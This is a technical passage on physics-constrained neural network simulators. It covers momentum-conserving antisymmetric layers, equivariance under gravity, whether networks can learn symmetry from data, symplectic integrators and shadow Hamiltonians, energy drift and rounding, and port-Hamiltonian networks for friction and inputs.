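One remedy is to make the messages antisymmetric, so that fⱼᵢ = −fᵢⱼ, where fᵢⱼ is the force of particle j on particle i. This is Newton's third law. The two-mass network applied it to a single pair by adding F to one momentum and subtracting it from the other, and antisymmetric messages apply it to every pair. In the layer above, the offset xᵢ − xⱼ already changes sign when i and j swap places, so the code only has to give both directions of an edge the same weight. Averaging the weights 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.2 for each, the masses move to −0.2 and 1.2, and their centre stays at 0.5. If the masses differ, the code has to treat the messages as forces and divide each by the mass it acts on. It must also carry over the old velocities without multiplying them by φᵥ. Total momentum then stays constant because the forces in each pair cancel.

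Antisymmetry alone does not guarantee energy conservation. The force fᵢⱼ = −c(vᵢ − vⱼ), with c positive, obeys Newton's third law and is equivariant, but it removes kinetic energy by slowing the particles relative to each other until they all have the same velocity.

To conserve angular momentum, the forces between two particles must also point along the line between them. The total angular momentum is the sum of xᵢ × pᵢ over all particles, where pᵢ is the momentum of particle i and × is the cross product. A pair with opposite forces changes it at the rate (xᵢ − xⱼ) × fᵢⱼ, which is zero only if the forces point along that line. If the network pushes the left mass of a pair down and the right mass up equally hard, total momentum stays at zero but the pair starts to spin. The messages of Garcia Satorras and colleagues do point along the line, so they also conserve angular momentum when their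 weights are equal and they are used as forces.

The other remedy is to have the network output a potential energy V that doesn't change when the whole system shifts or rotates, and to compute the forces as fᵢ = −∂V/∂xᵢ. The motion then follows from a Hamiltonian, the kinetic energy plus V, so by Noether's theorem linear momentum, angular momentum and the learned energy all stay constant, up to the solver's error.

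The potential gives the stronger guarantee but takes more computation, because the software has to differentiate V at every step. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that molecular models run two to three times as fast if they output forces directly. Unlike antisymmetric forces, a potential also cannot represent friction, which matters for sand and viscous liquids.

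### Fluids and grains

Prantl, Ummenhofer and colleagues (2022) built Newton's third law into a simulator of liquids in *Guaranteed Conservation of Momentum for Learning Particle-based Fluid Dynamics*. At each time step, ordinary code first moves the particles under gravity and other outside forces. The network then outputs a correction to each particle's position. These corrections amount to internal forces, so only they have to add up to zero.

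Their last layer computes the correction for a particle at x as

Σₖ (f(x) + fₖ) g(xₖ − x),

where k runs over its neighbours, f(x) and fₖ are features, and g is a learned function of the offset, called a kernel. The code stores half of the kernel's values and fills in the other half by reflecting them through the centre and reversing their signs, so g(−r) = −g(r). Swapping two particles leaves the sum of their features unchanged and reverses the sign of g, so their contributions cancel. The cancellation requires every particle that acts on another to receive a correction itself. Prantl and colleagues constrain only this last layer and leave the earlier layers free, because antisymmetric kernels restrict what a network can learn.

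A version without the antisymmetric layer did very well on single steps but poorly on every measure taken over whole sequences. Adding the layer reduced the momentum error from 0.095 to zero and brought the distribution of velocities closer to the true one. Long-term stability clearly improved only when the network also processed the liquid at several scales and was trained on states from its own rollouts.

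A smaller experiment shows how the constraint can change what a network learns. Prantl and colleagues trained two networks on columns of liquid standing on a floor, where the network must move each particle back up after gravity pulls it down. An unconstrained network can do this by lifting every particle by a fixed amount. A network with the antisymmetric layer has to hold the liquid up through forces between particles, as pressure does. Both networks worked on columns of new heights. When the liquid was in free fall, the error (in thousandths) was 46.4 for the unconstrained network, 19.7 for a conventional solver and about 6 for the antisymmetric network.

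The new simulator's error was 24 per cent lower than that of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues' network on their water data. When both were tested on droplets colliding without gravity, which the training data did not include, the older network's error was almost three times the new simulator's. Part of that difference must come from how the two handle gravity, since the older network learned it in its weights, while the new simulator is given it separately.

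This simulator conserves linear momentum but not necessarily angular momentum, because its kernel does not make the network rotation-equivariant and its forces need not point along the line between two particles. The network of Garcia Satorras and colleagues is rotation-equivariant but can violate conservation of linear momentum.

Later designs loosened the constraint. *DualFluidNet* (2023) and *A Pioneering Neural Network Method for Efficient and Robust Fluid Simulation* (2024) both combine antisymmetric convolutions with unconstrained ones, on the grounds that the antisymmetric kind learns less easily. Prantl and colleagues' proof covers such a mixture only if an antisymmetric layer produces the final correction. Unconstrained corrections added at the end may not cancel, so the guarantee no longer holds.

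*TRACE*, a 2026 preprint by Zhou, Yousefpour and colleagues on sand-like materials, keeps momentum conservation as a hard constraint. For each contact between two grains, the network predicts a repulsive force and a friction force along the surface, and the code applies both to the two grains in opposite directions. Each contact also has a memory, because friction depends on how far the surfaces have already slid. On collapsing columns of grains, position errors in long rollouts were 31 to 62 per cent lower than those of two earlier graph simulators. The comparison does not isolate the effect of momentum conservation, because the memory is also new. The design does not guarantee conservation of angular momentum. Friction acts sideways to the line between two grains, and in reality the grains' spin balances its turning effect, but the simulated grains have no spin.

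### When gravity breaks the symmetry

Gravity gives a scene near the ground a preferred direction, so full rotation equivariance is wrong there. If the input to an equivariant network is a single ball at rest in empty space, every rotation about the ball's centre leaves the input unchanged, so it must also leave the predicted displacement unchanged. Only a zero displacement meets this condition, so the network predicts that the ball will not fall, whatever data it was trained on.

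Some symmetry remains under gravity. If a row of dominoes is turned to face another way, the dominoes fall in a new direction but otherwise move as before. Han and colleagues call a network subequivariant if it is equivariant only under the rotations and reflections Q that leave the gravity vector g unchanged (Qg = g). These are the rotations about the vertical axis and the reflections in vertical planes.

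To build such a network, they start from a fully equivariant form. Collect the input vectors, such as offsets and velocities, as the columns of a matrix Z, and let the output be ZV, where an ordinary network computes the matrix V from the inner products ZᵀZ and from features without direction, such as material. Rotating Z does not change the inner products, so V stays the same and the output rotates with Z. Han and colleagues then add g as one more column:

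output = [Z, g] V, with V computed from [Z, g]ᵀ[Z, g].

The inner products now include v·g, which indicates whether a particle is rising or falling, and the output can include a multiple of g, so the ball can fall. If Qg = g, then [QZ, g] = Q[Z, g] and the earlier argument applies. This form can provably approximate every function with the reduced symmetry as closely as desired.

Across eight kinds of scenes with colliding, rolling and falling objects, the simulator was on average more than 3 per cent more accurate than earlier graph simulators at predicting whether objects would touch. On a set of three falling rigid bodies, it halved the squared rollout error. The full simulator also treats contacts within and between objects separately, which contributes to these results.

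A system with less symmetry has fewer conserved quantities. For example, if the forces come from a potential that includes uniform gravity, a system in free flight conserves its horizontal momentum and its angular momentum about a vertical axis, but not its vertical momentum.

Gravity is easy to add because its direction is known. But when a simulator models a protein without the surrounding water, no single vector describes the water's effect on the protein. Wu, Hou and colleagues (2024) therefore give an equivariant network several past states as input in *Equivariant Spatio-Temporal Attentive Graph Networks to Simulate Physical Dynamics*, because the protein's recent motion carries information about the water.

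### Can a network learn the symmetry from data?

Instead of building rotations into the architecture, a developer can train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data (data augmentation). Bigi and colleagues estimate how many copies each symmetry of an atomic system would need, assuming that predictions change noticeably when atoms move by about 0.1 ångström (0.01 nanometres). Rotations of an atom's surroundings, out to 4 ångströms, would take about 20,000 copies, which a large dataset can supply because similar arrangements occur in many orientations. Reordering 30 neighbours would take 30! copies, a number with 33 digits, and shifts in unbounded space would take infinitely many. Nearly all molecular networks therefore build in shifts and reorderings, and the dispute is over whether to build in rotations too.

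*Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* (Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, 2024) tested what a network loses when it has to learn rotations. The researchers used PET, a network that predicts potential energy and has symmetry under shifts and reorderings of atoms built in, but not under rotations. They trained it on 1,593 configurations of bulk water, giving each a new random orientation on every pass through the data. In a simulation of 512 molecules of liquid water, the molecules showed almost no preferred orientation, and the rates at which they moved and turned did not change measurably when the researchers averaged each prediction over 36 rotations and reflections. In ice, the error in the relative energies of different crystal arrangements was about 0.02 millielectronvolts per molecule, compared with differences of about 0.3 millielectronvolts between the arrangements.

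They also simulated a single water molecule in a vacuum, far from anything in the training data. Energy stayed constant for several nanoseconds, but the molecule's angular momentum slowly changed direction, as if an external torque were acting on it. Noether's theorem predicts this pattern for a potential that depends on absolute orientation but not on time. Averaging over rotations greatly slowed the change but didn't stop it.

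The case for building rotations in rests mostly on accuracy per unit of computing. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one on simulated collisions of three to ten rigid objects. The networks saw the objects at two moments and predicted their positions at the next. The researchers varied the training computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, written C, and fitted the best achievable loss as

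1.03/C^0.268 for the standard network and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

The equivariant network's loss was about half the standard network's at every compute budget. By the first formula, a standard network needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. The saving in training time is probably smaller, because networks with the same nominal operation count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently. With fewer training examples, the standard network fell further behind, but training it for thousands of passes with rotated copies of the examples closed that additional gap. These losses measure one-step error, not rollout error.

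The two exponents in these formulas agree within their uncertainty, so the advantage looks like a constant factor. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with computation. They trained four kinds of message-passing network on up to 34 million molecules, each seen once. As computation increased, the loss fell faster in equivariant networks than in an unconstrained one, and fastest in eSEN, a network with higher-order tensors. This held whether they measured computation in operations or hours. Adding a training penalty for errors on rotated copies did not give the same benefit, and averaging predictions over rotations lowered the unconstrained network's loss only by a constant factor.

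The newest results suggest the opposite. Bigi and colleagues, in a preprint revised in June 2026, scaled PET up to 730 million parameters. On a benchmark for finding stable crystals, it scored 0.924 and eSEN scored 0.925, where 1 is perfect, and PET had the lowest error on heat-related vibrations among the five leading open models. These scores used predictions averaged over rotations, though averaging made little difference to most of them. On a benchmark of small molecules and peptides, a PET model with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. It was trained for three times as many passes through the data, but Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was about the same.

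These results weaken the claim that symmetry has to be built in for accuracy at scale, because the unconstrained PET matches the design that scaled best for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic message-passing network that got worse as they added layers, while PET uses a transformer within each atom's neighbourhood and trains for many passes over the data. Each of the three comparisons also varies something besides rotational symmetry. Some of the researchers have an interest in the outcome, since Ceriotti's group develops PET and Brehmer and colleagues had designed the equivariant transformer they tested.

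High accuracy does not remove the small asymmetries. Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax 256,963 crystal structures, moving the atoms until the forces on them almost vanished. With energy-derived forces, 70 per cent of the structures kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 ångström, and 88 per cent to within 0.1. In one form of titanium, symmetry makes the true forces on the atoms zero although the structure is unstable, so an equivariant model leaves the atoms in place. PET's small errors moved them, and they settled into a different crystal structure. That can help in a search for stable materials, but it is an error if the task is to study the original structure.

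A guarantee matters most for inputs unlike the training data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), a study of image networks, found that network size and training can affect learned equivariance more than architecture does, but that all kinds of network were less equivariant on new images than on training images. Even some networks designed to be equivariant broke the symmetry, because their layers created detail too fine for the pixel grid. The layer of Garcia Satorras and colleagues has no such grid, so its proof of equivariance holds up to rounding error. Langer and colleagues write that for a network that learned its symmetry, "no amount of testing can guarantee that there are no corner cases", and they cite the lone water molecule in their own work as an example.

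Averaging a non-equivariant network's predictions over more rotations brings it as close to exact equivariance as the user wants, but the computation grows with the number of rotations. Langer and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, applying one random rotation before each prediction. This removes any preferred direction on average, but the forces vary at random from step to step, so energy is no longer conserved. They had to add a thermostat, an algorithm that corrects the particles' speeds to keep the temperature steady.

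## Does the guarantee survive numerical integration?

The proof that a Hamiltonian network keeps its learned energy Ĥ constant assumes continuous time and exact arithmetic. A simulator moves in time steps of finite length h and rounds the numbers it stores. Whether Ĥ stays constant in a rollout therefore depends partly on the integrator, the rule that uses rates of change to compute the next state.

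### Two ways to take a step

Suppose a network has learned the spring's energy perfectly, so that Ĥ = H = p²/2 + q²/2. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, multiplies the current rates of change by h and adds them to the state:

q′ = q + hp and p′ = p − hq.

Squaring and adding these gives q′² + p′² = (1 + h²)(q² + p²). With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After 1,000 steps, or about 16 oscillations, the energy is about 21,000 times its starting value. Each step follows a tangent to the circle of constant energy, so it always ends outside the circle. This error comes from the integration method rather than the network, so hand-written simulators can have the same problem. Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, has it at its default step size.

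Symplectic Euler updates the momentum first and then moves the mass with the new momentum:

p′ = p − hq and q′ = q + hp′.

This takes no more computation, but it keeps p² + q² − hpq exactly constant from one step to the next, as substituting the two formulas shows. The states stay on a nearly circular ellipse instead of a circle. With h = 0.1 and a start from rest, the energy stays within about 5 per cent of its initial value, however long the rollout lasts.

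The rule is symplectic because each of its two updates slides points parallel to one axis, by an amount that depends only on the other coordinate. This preserves area, just as sliding the cards of a deck over each other doesn't change the area of the deck's side. An explicit Euler step instead enlarges every area by 1 per cent.

The leapfrog method, also called velocity Verlet, splits the momentum update into two halves, one before the mass moves and one after. On the spring it conserves p² + (1 − h²/4)q², so the energy varies by only 0.25 per cent at the same step size.

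A non-symplectic integrator can still be the better choice for a short rollout. The standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the rates four times per step, removes about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ of the spring's energy per step at h = 0.1, so losing 5 per cent would take 3.7 million steps. But the loss accumulates, and *Variational Integrator Graph Networks for Learning Energy Conserving Dynamical Systems* (Desai, Roberts and Mattheakis, 2021) reports that over long rollouts even low-order symplectic integrators conserve energy as well as high-order Runge-Kutta methods.

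### The shadow Hamiltonian

The conserved ellipse is an example of a general property of symplectic integrators. Numerical analysts explain it by backward error analysis, which looks for a modified system that the integrator solves exactly. If the integrator is symplectic, the modified system is also Hamiltonian, and its energy H̃ is known as the shadow Hamiltonian. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum (2021), in *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems*, give the series for symplectic Euler, which for one coordinate begins

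H̃ = H − (h/2)(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) + terms in h², h³ and so on.

For the spring, the first two terms are (p² + q² − hpq)/2, half the quantity that symplectic Euler conserves. Adding the remaining terms only multiplies this expression by a constant, which is 1.0017 when h = 0.1. The computed states therefore lie exactly on a trajectory of a slightly different system, which oscillates 0.04 per cent faster than the real spring. After about 1,200 oscillations, the computed mass is half a cycle ahead of the real one, although its energy is still within 5 per cent of the correct value.

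For most systems the series doesn't converge, so mathematicians cut it off after a number of terms proportional to 1/h. The integrator then conserves the truncated H̃ up to an exponentially small error. According to *Symplectic integrators in sub-Riemannian geometry*, this holds over times of order e^(h₀/2h), where h₀ is a constant that depends on the system. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum add that during this time the true energy oscillates within a band of width proportional to hʳ, where r is the order of the method (1 for symplectic Euler and 2 for leapfrog). For non-symplectic methods, the energy error is generally proportional to thʳ, so it grows with the time t.

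The time limit is finite but can be very long. If e^(h₀/2h) is 22,000 at one step size, halving the step raises it to about 485 million. For a neural network, though, h₀ is usually unknown.

The theorem also has conditions that a learned simulator can fail to meet.

- The energy function must be very smooth. *Geometric Integration of Hamiltonian Systems Perturbed by Rayleigh Damping* (2011) states the theorem for real-analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point. A network with tanh activations satisfies this, but one with ReLU activations doesn't.
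- The computed states must stay in a bounded region.
- The step must be short compared with the fastest motion in the system. On the spring, once h exceeds 2, the curves of constant p² + q² − hpq are hyperbolas that run off to infinity. Symplectic Euler still conserves this quantity exactly, while the energy grows without limit.
- The step size normally has to stay fixed, because H̃ depends on it. A program that changes its step during a rollout also changes which H̃ it conserves.

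Even if all four conditions hold, the computed trajectory agrees closely with the exact trajectory of the shadow system only over short times, as *A Conjecture about Molecular Dynamics* points out. The long-time result concerns energy, not the positions of individual atoms.

With a Hamiltonian network, the integrator nearly conserves the shadow of the learned Ĥ, not of the true H. The error in the true energy therefore combines the network's error with the integrator's. In experiments by Gruver and colleagues, the energy error was considerably larger than the solver's numerical error, so a more accurate solver would not have removed most of it.

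### Why an integrator can't usually conserve both

Ge and Marsden showed in *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988) that an integrator generally cannot be symplectic and also conserve H exactly. Choudhary, Kungurtsev and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Symplectic Neural Networks for learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians*, writing that an integrator with a fixed time step can do both only if it samples the exact solution.

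The shadow Hamiltonian H̃ gives an informal version of the argument. If a symplectic integrator conserved H exactly, H would be constant along the shadow motion, so {H, H̃} = 0. As in the proof of Noether's theorem, swapping the two functions only reverses the bracket's sign, so H̃ would also be constant along the true motion. If the system has no conserved quantities apart from functions of its energy, H̃ must then be a function of H. The integrator would therefore follow the true curves in phase space exactly, and only its speed along them could be wrong, by a factor that depends only on the energy.

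The spring is an example of this exception. The implicit midpoint rule evaluates the rates of change halfway between the old state and the new one. On the spring, each step rotates the state by an angle of 2 arctan(h/2), which preserves both area and energy. At h = 0.1 the angle is 0.09992 instead of 0.1, so the mass stays on the correct circle but moves 0.08 per cent too slowly. On a pendulum the same rule is still symplectic, but the energy oscillates.

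The midpoint rule requires more computation because the new state appears on both sides of the equation. Symplectic Euler and leapfrog avoid this extra work only if the energy is separable, meaning that it is a function of momentum plus a function of position. Choudhary, Kungrutsev and colleagues (2024) use the midpoint rule for non-separable energies in *Learning Generalized Hamiltonians using fully Symplectic Mappings*. Their program estimates the new state with an ordinary Runge-Kutta step, then improves the estimate by applying the midpoint formula repeatedly. If it stops before the estimates converge, the step is only approximately symplectic.

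### Networks that learn the step

Observations are often snapshots taken at a fixed interval, without rates of change. A network can learn to map each snapshot directly to the next, which also allows steps too long for an ordinary integrator. Designers have to constrain the map itself to keep such a network symplectic.

*SympNets* (2020) does this by composing simple layers. A typical layer either adds the gradient of a learned function V(q) to p and leaves q unchanged, or adds the gradient of a learned function T(p) to q and leaves p unchanged. Each layer is symplectic for the same reason as each half of a symplectic Euler step, so any stack of layers is symplectic too, whatever the weights. The paper also proves that such stacks can approximate any symplectic map, but training may not find a good approximation. *Learning Deterministic and Stochastic Forced Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) explains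 that a SympNet amounts to a chain of symplectic integrator steps, each with its own separable energy. According to *Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems* (2024), adding up these energies gives an estimate of the system's energy, with an error proportional to h. A SympNet learns the motion over one interval, so its user can't freely choose another step size.

Another approach uses a generating function, a single function that determines a whole symplectic map. *Learning Hamiltonian Systems with Pseudo-symplectic Neural Network* (2025) credits Chen and Tao with introducing networks of this type. Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti (2025), in *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics*, train a network to output a function S of the average momentum p̄ = (p + p′)/2 and the average position q̄ = (q + q′)/2. The step is then

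q′ − q = ∂S/∂p̄ and p′ − p = −∂S/∂q̄.

These are Hamilton's equations with S in place of hH. Training is easy because the averages can be computed from the old and new states in the data. Prediction requires solving for the new state by iteration, as in the midpoint rule. Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti take the first guess from an unconstrained network that predicts the next state directly.

They tested the method on liquid water at 300 kelvin, with steps of 2 femtoseconds, eight times as long as those that generated the training data. With the direct network alone, the energy, corrected for heat exchanged with the thermostat, drifted strongly, and oxygen and hydrogen atoms settled at different temperatures, which cannot happen in equilibrium. More iterations reduced both errors and brought the arrangement and diffusion of the molecules closer to the reference values. In a simulation of germanium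 telluride with steps of 30 femtoseconds, the direct network alone was already nearly right, with temperatures less than 20 kelvin apart, and 16 iterations removed the difference. Each step with iterations takes substantially more computation than a direct prediction.

Variational integrator networks start from the action instead. As Desai and colleagues describe them, their architecture follows the equation of motion that results from replacing the action integral with a sum over time steps. For a particle of mass 1 in a learned potential V, a simple version of the sum is

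Σₙ h [(qₙ₊₁ − qₙ)²/2h² − V(qₙ)].

Requiring that small changes in qₙ leave the sum unchanged to first order gives

qₙ₊₁ = 2qₙ − qₙ₋₁ − h²V′(qₙ).

This is the leapfrog method written in positions alone, so it is symplectic for every smooth V. If there are several particles and shifting them all by the same amount leaves V unchanged, a discrete version of Noether's theorem implies that the total momentum is also exactly constant.

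Desai and colleagues combined this design with graph networks and higher-order integrators, and tested many combinations on noisy data from springs, pendulums and gravitating bodies. Networks that learned a potential consistently did best, and those that did so on a graph had the lowest errors in state and energy on most systems. Part of the gain therefore comes from giving the network less to learn.

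A symplectic map doesn't have to conserve energy. The map that doubles q and halves p preserves area, and a SympNet can represent it, but it quadruples the energy of a stretched spring at every step. The shadow Hamiltonian argument applies to a family of maps, one for each step size h, that approaches the identity as h goes to zero. A network trained at one step size gives only a single map, so Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti assume that retraining at other step sizes would change S smoothly, and derive long-time energy conservation from that assumption. The architecture guarantees symplecticity once the iteration has converged, but the energy result also depends on the training.

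### An energy that depends on the step size

Suppose a developer trains Ĥ by running symplectic Euler with h = 0.1 and comparing the result with snapshots of a real spring. To fit the snapshots perfectly, the network must learn an energy that cancels the integrator's error. Working backwards from the exact motion gives

Ĥ = 0.502(p² + q²) + 0.050pq.

Rollouts at h = 0.1 are then exact, so the true energy is constant at every step, even though Ĥ is not the true energy. If a user reduces the step to 0.001 for accuracy, the rollout follows the contours of Ĥ and the true energy oscillates by about 5 per cent. An energy test of such a simulator therefore applies only to the integrator and step size used in the test.

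Offen and Ober-Blöbaum use this effect deliberately. They learn the compensating energy with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions, and then run the same integrator they used in the fit. On a pendulum with h = 0.3 and 700 training points, the true energy stayed within a band about 4 × 10⁻⁷ wide. Symplectic Euler with the exact energy would have needed a step 10,000 times smaller to match this. When a Gaussian process was trained to predict the next state directly, without Hamiltonian structure, the pendulum's energy rose steadily.

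They also tested the Hénon-Heiles system, a simple model of a star moving around the centre of a galaxy. The star can escape if its energy exceeds a threshold, and they started it 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ below that threshold. With the exact energy function and h = 0.1, symplectic Euler kept the energy error within a band of about 0.03, as the theory predicts, but the star escaped. With the learned compensating energy, the band was about 2 × 10⁻⁵ wide and the star stayed bound throughout the simulation, although a band of that width doesn't rule out escape. A simulation with a bounded energy error can therefore still be qualitatively wrong if the system is close to a threshold.

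Applying the shadow series to the learned function undoes the compensation and recovers an estimate of the true energy. For the pendulum, the difference between this estimate and the true energy had a standard deviation of at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. An examiner should make this correction before comparing a learned energy with the known one.

### When the learned energy jumps

Deriving forces from an energy does not ensure conservation if the energy function has jumps. *From Evaluation to Design* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a molecular network of 60 million parameters. In one version, each atom receives information only from its k nearest neighbours. As atoms move, the neighbours ranked k and k + 1 can swap places. One then leaves the calculation and the other enters it, so the predicted energy jumps.

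Automatic differentiation computes the slope on either side of a jump in energy but not the jump itself, so the forces don't account for it. Suppose an atom crosses the boundary at a point where the energy rises by 0.03, then returns to its starting position through a point where the energy drops by 0.01. The forces have done 0.02 units of net work around a closed loop, so the atom has gained that much kinetic energy. A shorter time step doesn't help, because the proof that Ĥ is constant requires a derivative at every point of the path, which doesn't exist at the jump.

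Liu and colleagues replaced the abrupt ranking with a smooth one. A neighbour's rank becomes a sum of sigmoid functions, one for each other neighbour. Each function rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the neighbour being ranked becomes more distant than the other one. Its influence fades smoothly to zero as its rank approaches k. Liu and colleagues simulated seven molecules for 100 picoseconds, in steps of 1 femtosecond, with three versions of the network.

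| Version | Force error on test data (meV/Å) | Energy drift (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| Forces from the energy, abrupt neighbour graph | 3.01 | 19.10 |
| Forces from the energy, smooth neighbour graph | 3.02 | 0.678 |
| Forces predicted directly | 4.22 | 260,000 |

A drift of 19 is large, since the average kinetic energy of an atom at room temperature is about 39 millielectronvolts (meV). Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.678 to the integrator's error on its first step. The first two versions were almost equally accurate on the test data, so the usual error measurements would not have revealed the fault.

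Even an energy function without jumps can change too sharply for the step size. To detect abrupt changes in the forces, Liu and colleagues stretched and compressed one bond in each of 485 molecules and compared the resulting force changes with those from quantum-mechanical calculations. Increasing the network from 3.8 million to 60 million parameters cut its force error from 6.63 to 3.02 meV per ångström, but made its worst abrupt changes about 20 per cent larger. The direct-force version had enormous energy drift but scored better on this test than the smooth-graph version, so smooth forces don't guarantee energy conservation either.

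### Rounding

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double precision. Laws that hold exactly in the equations therefore hold only approximately in a running program. In the two-mass network with built-in momentum conservation, the changes to the two momenta are exactly opposite, but the computer rounds each new momentum separately, so their total can change slightly. In single precision, a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per step would add up over a million steps to about 0.006 per cent if the errors had random signs, and to 6 per cent if they all had the same sign.

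Rounding also breaks exact symmetry. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, so renumbering the particles can change a sum of messages. Shifting the scene can cause larger errors. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so two particles 0.03 apart may be stored at the same position if the scene is shifted that far from the origin. An equivariant network then receives a different scene rather than a shifted copy. Keeping coordinates close to the origin or storing them in double precision reduces the problem.

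In a chaotic system, a difference in the last digit eventually becomes large. If differences grow tenfold per unit of time, a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ reaches order 1 after seven units, and one of 10⁻¹⁶ after sixteen. Even with a perfectly equivariant network, a rollout from the original scene will therefore separate from a rollout of a rotated copy. An examiner has to test equivariance over single steps or short rollouts.

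## What if the system loses energy or is pushed?

A Hamiltonian network describes a closed system in which every force comes from an energy function. Few engineered systems are like this, because joints have friction, motors add energy, feet and grippers hit things, and simulators usually leave out part of the surroundings. A Hamiltonian network can't fit a system with these features exactly, even with unlimited data.

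### An error that data cannot remove

Suppose the mass on the spring has friction, so that dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q − γp. Friction shrinks every patch of states in the phase plane at the rate γ, but a Hamiltonian network's predicted motion preserves area. Let e be the predicted rates of change minus the true ones. The divergence of a flow is the rate at which it expands areas, so the divergence of e is γ everywhere. By the divergence theorem, the total outward flow of e across a circle of radius r around the origin is γ times the circle's area, or γπr². Dividing by the circumference gives an average outward error of γr/2. The error is therefore at least γr/2 somewhere on every such circle, which is half the largest friction force on that circle.

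The function Ĥ = (q² + p² + γqp)/2 reaches this limit, with an error of exactly γr/2 at every state. Each of its rollouts traces the same ellipse forever. With γ = 0.1, the real mass's swings shrink to 8 per cent of their initial size after 50 units of time, while the predicted swings don't shrink. As *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) points out, no conservative system can have an asymptotically stable equilibrium, a resting state to which nearby states return.

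With a motor, the same position q and momentum p lead to different accelerations depending on how hard the motor pushes. A network that receives only q and p has to predict one acceleration for all of these cases, so at best it predicts an average.

### Adding friction and inputs to the equations

Port-Hamiltonian systems extend Hamilton's equations with a term for energy loss and a term for outside inputs. Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, write them as

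ẋ = [J(x) − R(x)]∇H(x) + G(x)u, with output y = G(x)ᵀ∇H(x).

Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the list of inputs, such as motor forces. The matrix J moves energy within the system and is antisymmetric (Jᵀ = −J). The matrix R removes energy and is symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀRv is never negative for any vector v. G determines how the inputs act on the state.

For a spring with friction and an outside force u, J is the same matrix as in a Hamiltonian network. R has a single nonzero entry, γ, which acts on the momentum, and G is the column (0, 1). The output y is then p, which equals the velocity, so yu is force times velocity, which is the power the force supplies.

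The chain rule gives the rate at which the stored energy changes:

dH/dt = ∇HᵀJ∇H − ∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu = −∇HᵀR∇H + yᵀu.

The J term vanishes through the same cancellation as in a Hamiltonian network. The R term is never positive, so dH/dt ≤ yᵀu. Energy can change, but it can't rise faster than the inputs supply it. For the spring, dH/dt = −γp² + pu.

A port-Hamiltonian network learns some or all of these terms. One network outputs Ĥ, and another outputs a lower-triangular matrix L, from which the code computes R̂ = LLᵀ. This makes R̂ positive semidefinite for any weights, like the mass matrix of a Deep Lagrangian Network. Computing J as A − Aᵀ would make it antisymmetric for any matrix A, but Neary and Topcu assume that J is known. J is easy to write down when the state consists of positions and canonical momenta. *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) instead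 applies a port-Hamiltonian network to learned coordinates, so users don't have to supply canonical ones.

The inequality alone does not keep a rollout bounded. If Ĥ = p²/2 − q²/2, then dq/dt = p and dp/dt = q. Without any input, q and p can grow exponentially while Ĥ stays constant, because the changes in its two terms cancel. Passivity, the property that a system can't generate energy internally, therefore also requires the energy to have a lower limit. Neary and Topcu claim only cyclo-passivity, a weaker property that doesn't require this limit.

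*Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* closes this gap by giving Ĥ a single minimum and making it grow without limit in every direction. If R is also strictly positive definite, every rollout without input settles at the minimum. *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations* (2024) proves that rollouts converge to it exponentially fast if R damps every direction of the state space by at least a fixed amount. Ordinary friction does not meet this condition, because it acts on momentum but not on position. A single minimum is also wrong for systems that can rest in more than one position, such as a light switch. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2026) addresses such systems.

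The inequality applies to learned quantities, as energy conservation does in a Hamiltonian network. Suppose a network has learned everything about the spring correctly except that Ĝ is (0, 2) instead of (0, 1). Every push then adds momentum twice as fast as it should, so the true energy rises by 2pu when the force supplies only pu. The network still satisfies its own inequality because its output ŷ is 2p.

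Friction turns motion into heat, and metriplectic networks include this heat in the model. *Meta-learning Structure-Preserving Dynamics* (Jing, Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2026) tests them alongside Hamiltonian networks. For the spring, one would add a variable for heat that grows at the rate γp². Mechanical energy plus heat then stays exactly constant, and entropy never decreases. To check this conservation law against measurements, a developer has to record temperatures as well as positions.

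### SymODEN

Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty (2019), in *Symplectic ODE-Net*, introduced SymODEN, a Hamiltonian network with inputs but no friction. It has separate networks for the inverse mass matrix, the potential energy V and the input matrix g in

dq/dt = ∂Ĥ/∂p and dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q + g(q)u.

Training uses short trajectories, each with one of five constant forces between −2 and 2. The force is added to the state as an extra variable with a zero rate of change, so a standard neural ODE can process it. After training, the user can vary the force over time.

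Zhong and colleagues used the learned potential V to design a controller. Its torque cancels V, replaces it with a potential whose minimum is at the upright position, and adds damping. In simulation, the controller swung a pendulum up and held it upright, with torques of up to 7.5, almost four times the largest in the training data.

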